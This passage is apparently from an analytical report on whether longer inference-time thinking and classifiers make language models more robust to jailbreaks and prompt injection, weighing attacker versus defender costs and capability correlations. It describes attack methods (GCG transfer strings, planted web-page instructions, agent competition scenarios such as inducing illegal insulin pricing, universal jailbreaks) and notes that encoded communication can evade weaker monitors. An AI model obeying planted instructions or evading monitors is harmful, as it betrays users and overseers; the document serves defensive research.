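An attacker can also search for adversarial strings on one model and use them against another. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried the resulting strings on Qwen3-8B. The strings worked on 15% of requests on one benchmark and 6% on the other. These rates are low, but the search took very little compute. If a provider made its own model think longer, this search would not need any more compute, though the strings might be less likely to work.

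All the models in this study have eight billion parameters or fewer, and the attacks did not adapt to particular defences. The researchers also did not vary how long the models thought, so they did not measure how much thinking adds to an attacker's costs, although their method could be used to do so.

### Comparing the two bills

The value of a defence that doubles the attacker's costs depends on how much it adds to the defender's. Encryption is the standard for comparison. Adding one bit to a key hardly changes the computation needed to encrypt a message, but it doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try.

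For a language model, suppose an attacker spends $F$ on preparing an attack and $c$ on each attempt, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$. One success then costs $F+c/p$ on average. If a defence adds $d$ to the cost of every request, and the provider serves $N$ requests for each success that an attacker is after, the ratio of the added costs is

$$r=\frac{\Delta(F+c/p)}{N\,d}.$$

The provider pays for all $N$ requests because it can't tell in advance which are attacks, while the attacker pays only for the attacks. $N$ is therefore the most important number in the formula, and it can be very large.

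Human attackers needed 11.0 attempts per success against o1-preview at the lowest level of thinking and 22.6 at the highest. As a rough illustration, if an attempt at these two levels cost as much as the short and long requests on Opus 5.5, a success would cost the attacker 22 cents at the lowest level and $7.64 at the highest, an increase of $7.42. With one attack in a million requests, the longer thinking would add $318,000 to the price of the traffic, and the attacker would pay about 0.002 cents more for every dollar added.

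Classifiers do far better on similarly rough assumptions. A 1% overhead on a million 2-cent requests comes to $200. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on Anthropic's final system and found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to find. At an invented wage of $50 an hour, that is $1,500 for the successful attacker's time and $85,000 for everyone's. The added cost of attack would be between 7.5 and 425 times the added cost of defence, assuming that a jailbreak costs almost nothing without classifiers.

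The second calculation overstates the value of the classifiers in some ways. They cover only a narrow subject, whereas thinking may help against many kinds of attack. An attacker can reuse a jailbreak until the provider notices it, which spreads the cost of finding it over many successes. Automated attacks such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking replace hours of paid human work with cheap queries. The first calculation understates the value of thinking if the provider would have paid for it anyway to improve accuracy, because $d$ is then zero and the provider gets any increase in the attacker's costs for free.

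A provider can improve the ratio by spending more only on suspicious requests. Anthropic does this with a probe that passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier. If a provider used a probe in the same way to give 16,000 tokens of thinking to only 5.5% of requests, the average request would cost about 1.7 cents more. That would nearly double the cost of a 2-cent request, far more than a classifier that adds 1%.

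Prompt injection makes the comparison worse for the defender. Someone who jailbreaks a model through a paid service pays for each attempt, including the model's thinking. In prompt injection, the attacker can pay once to write instructions on a public web page, and the users whose agents visit the page then pay for each attempt, including any extra thinking. Since $c$ is close to zero, longer thinking adds nothing to the attacker's cost per attempt, so it helps only if it makes the attack less likely to work.

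The ratio doesn't measure what is at stake. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a weakness matters in practice only if exploiting it is worth the cost to the attacker. An extra $7.42 may deter a spammer but won't deter someone who expects to steal $10,000. A provider may also accept a very poor ratio to prevent a mass-casualty weapon.

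## Whether the robustness is a safety property or a byproduct of capability

A provider that pays for longer thinking to get better answers may also get some robustness at no extra cost. Its customers have no reason to complain about that, but if the provider announces that the model has become safer, most people would assume it had worked on safety, when it may only have made the model more capable.

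The distinction also matters for research. If robustness comes with capability, companies will develop it for commercial reasons and safety researchers can work on something else. Otherwise, someone has to set out to develop it.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, give plausible arguments both for and against treating robustness as separate from capability. Resistance to poison doesn't make a person more intelligent, so robustness may be a separate quality in models too. But a superintelligent system surely wouldn't be fooled by a slightly altered photograph, so robustness may come by itself as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues trust neither argument and propose to settle the question by measurement.

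### A capability score built from twelve benchmarks

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" defines safetywashing as presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. The paper calls for safety research to pursue differential progress, meaning that a model's safety improves out of proportion to its other abilities. It counts a goal as a safety goal only if measurements can separate progress toward it from general gains in capability.

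The researchers first gave each model a single score for general capability. They took 26 chat models and their results on 12 benchmarks, including exam questions, school mathematics and common-sense puzzles. They rescaled every benchmark to the same average and spread, so that none counted for more just because its scores varied more. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, then found the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. If $B_{ij}$ is the rescaled result of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, and $v_j$ is the weight of that benchmark, the model's capability score is

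$$c_i=\sum_{j=1}^{12}B_{ij}\,v_j.$$

This single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation between the chat models. Scores ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, one of the largest. Among base models, which have had no chat training, the ranking by score nearly matched the ranking by training compute, with a correlation of 96.5%.

The researchers then ranked the models on each safety benchmark, with safer models ranked higher, and compared this ranking with the one by capability. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if two rankings agree completely, −100% if one reverses the other, and close to zero if they are unrelated. They treat anything below 40% as low. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation is hard to distinguish from another test of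 general ability.

### Jailbreaks and older tests of robustness

Robustness benchmarks differed enormously. The first six rows below cover chat models. The last two cover image classifiers, whose capability score was their ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Benchmark | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Questions that people wrote to fool older models | 81.5% |
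| AdvGLUE | Typos, swapped words and distracting sentences | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger changes of wording | 45.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | Ready-made templates from the internet | −31.4% |
| TAP | Requests rewritten by another language model | −42.8% |
| GCG | An optimised string at the end of the request | −28.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that are naturally hard to classify | 97.9% |
| PGD | Calculated changes to the pixels | −41.8% |

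The older language tests mostly measure how well a model reads. Scores on the ordinary AdvGLUE tasks, without any attack, already had a 61.7% correlation with capability, so adding typos and distractions hardly changed what the test measured. But more capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks and pixel attacks, and may have been worse.

With only 26 models, a correlation must exceed about 39% in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Of the three jailbreak correlations, only the one for TAP does. The safer conclusion is that the more capable models were not noticeably harder to jailbreak.

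Even a real negative correlation would be ambiguous. The requests came from HarmBench, a collection of 410 harmful tasks, and a very small model may look robust because it is too weak to do them. The o1 models sometimes looked robust for the same reason when they did very little thinking. Every model also faced the same attacks, which were not adapted to any of them.

### Objections to the method

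Several readers questioned the method in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's forum post presenting the paper. One pointed out that a correlation across models reflects the history of AI development rather than a property of the benchmark. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models may have had more safety training. If developers start removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, scores that now worsen with capability will begin to improve with it, even if the benchmark's questions stay the same. Someone who wanted a low correlation could also get one by choosing which models to include.

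One of the researchers largely agreed, writing that the correlations do not establish causation, depend on the models and benchmarks chosen, and may not hold for later models with new safety techniques. This researcher thought the comparison would make most sense among models built with the same mix of techniques, or even within one family. In the post's example of a correlation that changed over time, truthfulness seemed less tied to scale in weaker models than it later became.

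Another reader noted that a correlation ignores the size of the effect. If all 26 models scored between 80 and 82 on some safety test, in exact order of capability, the correlation would be 100%. But no company could advertise a two-point gain as a breakthrough, and a technique that added ten points would stand out. Ren and colleagues mention the slope but mostly report only the correlation.

A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good either, as the paper says. A test that measured nothing would also be uncorrelated with capability. This is a practical concern, since *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and documented significant shortcomings.

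These objections weaken any argument that uses the 2024 jailbreak correlations to predict how a reasoning model will behave with more inference-time compute, because those correlations come only from ordinary chat models. But the objections still don't justify a company in citing a rising ANLI score as progress in safety.

### What the 2025 agent competition found

The competition that Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute ran in spring 2025 provides more evidence on the same question. People attacked commercial models acting as agents with simulated tools in 44 scenarios. In one, a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients must never show one patient's record to another. In another, a sales agent must not charge more than the legal limit of $35 for a vial of insulin, and the attacker tries to make it sell at least 1,250 vials at ten times that price.

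More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and each of the 22 models failed at least once in every scenario. Planted instructions worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. The organisers turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. Most models failed in nearly all scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts.

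*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports limited correlation between robustness and capability, as measured by scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives an $R^2$ of 0.097 between the two, meaning that differences in capability account for about a tenth of the differences in robustness. The correlation is therefore about 0.31, with more capable models slightly harder to break.

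The correlation supports a weaker conclusion than the institute draws from it. With about 20 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly −15% to 65%. The competition's results therefore rule out that capability alone determines robustness, but not that the two are fairly strongly linked.

The organisers also found that GPT-4.5, which was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, was not proportionally more robust. The small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. This second comparison would be stronger evidence that robustness can vary while capability stays fixed if o4-mini had been in the competition. Because it was not, the benchmark contains no attacks that people had developed against it, which may have made it look more robust than it was.

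In the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, was not correspondingly more robust than the Gemini models that didn't. The organisers suggest that extra computation won't bring robustness unless the model uses it specifically to counter attacks, but they did not test this.

### The case for a byproduct

The strongest evidence that robustness from more reasoning is a byproduct of capability is that OpenAI obtained it with a method that wasn't aimed at attackers. Zaremba and colleagues only increased the reasoning effort, which they say improves performance "across the board".

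Developers will also have models think longer whether or not it makes them more robust, because customers pay for better answers. o1 would have thought just as long if OpenAI had never run the experiments. Ren and colleagues ask companies to claim safety gains only for differential progress. By that standard, a company that raises its default reasoning effort and reports fewer successful attacks cannot claim the reduction as a separate safety achievement.

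The robustness is no less real or useful if it is a byproduct of capability. But in that case, the next research grant should go to a problem that better models won't solve.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that robustness reliably appears as a byproduct. If it did, the steady growth in reasoning since o1 should have made models steadily harder to attack in every use, and it hasn't. Thinking made Opus 4.8 easier to attack in the browser, and it made three of the four open models that Ri and colleagues tested more willing to answer harmful requests. Since robustness improves in some models and tasks but not in others, it must depend on something besides the amount of thinking.

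### OpenAI's reply

Zaremba and colleagues concede that their work could be open to the charge of safetywashing, since more thinking does make a model more capable. But they don't believe their test sets are inherently tied to capability, and they note that Ren and colleagues found similar test sets to be "anti correlated" with it. From this they infer that capability gained through inference-time compute differs from capability gained through pretraining. They add that a developer can change the amount of thinking after training, and so use more of it where the stakes are high.

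The first part relies on resemblances that hold for only some of the tests. OpenAI's jailbreak tests resemble those in the table above. But one of OpenAI's two sets of difficult photographs was ImageNet-A, which has a 97.9% correlation with capability, the highest of any robustness test Ren and colleagues examined. The arithmetic and web-page tests, where thinking helped most, have no counterpart in their study. The closest match to the negatively correlated tests is the set of misuse requests, where longer thinking helped against ready-made jailbreaks but hardly at all against an adaptive attacker.

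The correlations are also weaker than the reply implies. In a footnote, OpenAI's researchers cite negative correlations between jailbreak robustness and pretraining compute of −15.2%, −22.5% and −9.2%, but these are based on at most 21 models, and none is distinguishable from zero. They do support the weaker claim that pretraining alone did not make models harder to jailbreak, which is enough for the contrast with thinking.

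A larger difficulty is that a correlation across models doesn't show what happens when one model thinks longer. Suppose a small model with thorough safety training scores 40 for capability and resists 80% of attacks, while a large model with little safety training scores 70 and resists 50%. If letting both think longer adds ten points to every figure, capability and robustness rise together within each model, but the large model remains more capable and less robust than the small one. Someone who compared only the two models would conclude that robustness falls as capability rises.

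If Ren and colleagues treated each effort level of o1 as a separate model and ran their analysis on OpenAI's arithmetic tests, they would probably find a strong positive correlation between capability and robustness. By that measure, the robustness would be tied to capability, as the critics say. The results for other chat models can't change this, because nobody varied the effort of those models.

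Ren and colleagues offer OpenAI a better defence. They would judge a new technique partly by whether it ties safety to scale, and in their forum post they say it would be ideal to find training methods that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. If jailbreak robustness used to be unrelated to capability, and OpenAI's way of training reasoning models made it rise with reasoning effort, then developing that training contributed to safety, though each later increase in effort would still be ordinary progress. This defence applies only to the extent that robustness rises with effort, and so far that link is stronger for planted text than for misuse requests.

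Accuracy on attacked photographs mixes robustness with general accuracy, so thinking can raise it without making a model more robust. Ren and colleagues describe a similar problem with the Brier score, a common measure of how well a model judges its own certainty. More accurate models get better Brier scores even if they judge their certainty no better, so the researchers recommend a measure without the accuracy component. For images, subtracting accuracy on the attacked photographs from accuracy on the unaltered versions gives the damage done by the attack. For o1-v, that gap never fell much below thirty points, which suggests that thinking mostly improved general accuracy.

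The second part of the reply is stronger. A developer can't repeat pretraining for one risky request, but a bank could have its assistant think briefly about opening hours and at length about every payment. Most payments don't need long thinking for accuracy, so the bank would be buying the extra thinking for security alone. Robustness bought separately is not a byproduct in the economic sense, even though the same tokens make the model more capable. This argument holds only if longer thinking makes the bank's assistant harder to attack.

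### The case for a safety property

Classifiers look like the opposite case, because companies install them to stop misuse. They add to the cost of running the main model but leave it unchanged, so it can't answer any new questions. If anything, they make the product slightly less capable by blocking some harmless requests.

The AI Security Institute's tests suggest that robustness depends more on the work a company puts into its defences than on a system's capability. The institute attributes most of the differences in protection to that work, and says it has seen no strong evidence that more capable systems are harder to attack when they have no additional safeguards. In one comparison, an expert took ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one system, and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

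That comparison covers only two systems, and the first attack used a publicly known weakness, which shortened the search. Companies also added other protections in that period, including new safety training and faster repair of known jailbreaks, so the difference can't be attributed to classifiers alone. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

Classifiers also benefit from general progress in models, though. The version of Anthropic's system that used Claude Haiku 4.5 owed part of its lower overhead to the newer model, and larger trained classifiers caught more attacks than smaller ones. Without doing new safety research, a company could rebuild an old classifier on a better base model and get one that needs less compute or catches more attacks. Part of the fall in overhead from 23.7% to about 1% is therefore a byproduct of capability.

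A classifier can also become less effective as the main model improves. The institute warns that a more capable main model may be easier to attack if its defences don't keep up, for example because the attacker and the model communicate in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't read. The company then has to improve the monitor each time it improves the main model. Probes that read the main model's activations may avoid some of this problem.

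Even so, better base models don't become classifiers by themselves; developers still have to train them for that job. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, small Haiku models trained as guards stopped more attacks than the larger, more capable Sonnet did with only instructions and examples. The training must therefore have supplied something that capability did not.

### Rules, and the skill of applying them

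A third position is that capability lets a model apply rules to unfamiliar cases, but people have to write the rules and train the model to respect them. Zaremba and colleagues come close to this position when they limit their claim to the last of their four conditions, the ability to apply the specification.

This view explains several results that are hard to explain under the other two. Longer thinking protected open-weight models against planted instructions when the prompt stated a rule against following them, but it did not improve Qwen3-8B's refusals of harmful requests, for which the prompt gave no rule. In the image experiments, the model with the most adversarial training gained the most from a written rule under the strongest attack. Wei and colleagues rewarded a small model for doing the right amount of reasoning about safety, but its robustness hardly improved until they also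 rewarded the right decision.

If robustness depends on both capability and training, and companies differ widely in how they train their models, then capability alone will predict robustness poorly. This would also explain the weak correlation between capability and robustness in the agent competition.

A weakness of this view is that it can explain almost any result. Someone who holds it can conclude that the rules were in place whenever thinking helps, and that something was missing from the rules or the training whenever it doesn't. OpenAI's explanation of its misuse results, that the policies were ambiguous, has the same weakness. To make the view testable, its supporters have to predict where thinking will help before they see the results.

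A suitable experiment would take two copies of one base model and train only one of them to follow a set of rules. It would test both at several levels of inference-time compute, with and without the rules in the prompt, against attackers who adapt to each model. If the mixed view is right, extra compute should add much more robustness when the model has both the rules and the training than when it has neither. If robustness is a byproduct of capability, extra compute should help about equally in all four conditions. The InternVL test on images comes closest to this design because it compared one model before and after adversarial training, but nobody has published an equivalent test for a frontier language model.

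### Three tests for each defence

Three questions distinguish the defences better than the labels "safety property" and "byproduct of capability" do. Does robustness change when capability stays the same? Would it have appeared if nobody had been trying to produce it? Does the same compute also help someone who misuses the model?

*Safetywashing* also gives a reason to ask about misuse. It includes a test of knowledge that could help with biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, scored so that less knowledge counts as safer. Scores on this test had correlations with capability between −81% and −88%, much stronger than those for jailbreaks. Greater capability can therefore raise many safety scores while making a model more dangerous if misused.

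| Defence | Does robustness change with capability held fixed? | Would it arrive without anyone seeking it? | Does the same spending help a misuser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer thinking in o1 and open-weight models | Hard to test, because effort raises both | Mostly, where it works | Yes |
| Thinking in Claude agents | Hard to test, and the effect varies by task | In coding, probably | Yes |
| Adversarial training of image encoders | Yes | No | Hardly |
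| Training a model to reason about its rules | Yes, but some models also refuse more harmless requests | No | No |
| Input and output classifiers | Yes | No | No |
| Monitors that reason from a written policy | Yes | No, though better base models improve them | No |

The setting that makes a model think longer also makes it more capable, so researchers can't in general vary thinking time while holding capability fixed. They can do so on a single task that the model already masters. Once o1 can reliably multiply two numbers, more thinking can't improve its multiplication, so any further fall in attack success must come from following the instruction to ignore the tagged text. This is the best evidence that longer thinking improves robustness by more than making the model's answers more accurate.

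Ren and colleagues would warn against relying for long on comparisons that hold the model constant. Early research on robustness to corrupted data proposed measures that controlled for capability, but later work moved away from them. Holding the model constant is still common in some fields. But if a safety score rises with capability and the benchmark becomes popular, Ren and colleagues expect strong pressure to raise the score by using a more capable model.

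Whether extra inference-time compute also helps a misuser depends on the attack. Someone who jailbreaks a model at high effort also benefits from its longer thinking, and probably gets a better answer. Someone who plants a prompt injection does not receive the answer, and benefits from the extra thinking only if the agent falls for the injection and then carries it out more competently. Adversarial training makes an image model more useful to a misuser only if the misuser's own targets are trying to fool it, as people evading a surveillance camera might.

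The answer for reasoning therefore differs between rows of the table. Reasoning in a chatbot helps any user, including an attacker who has bypassed its safeguards. The same amount of reasoning in a monitor helps only the provider, because the user receives only permission or a refusal.
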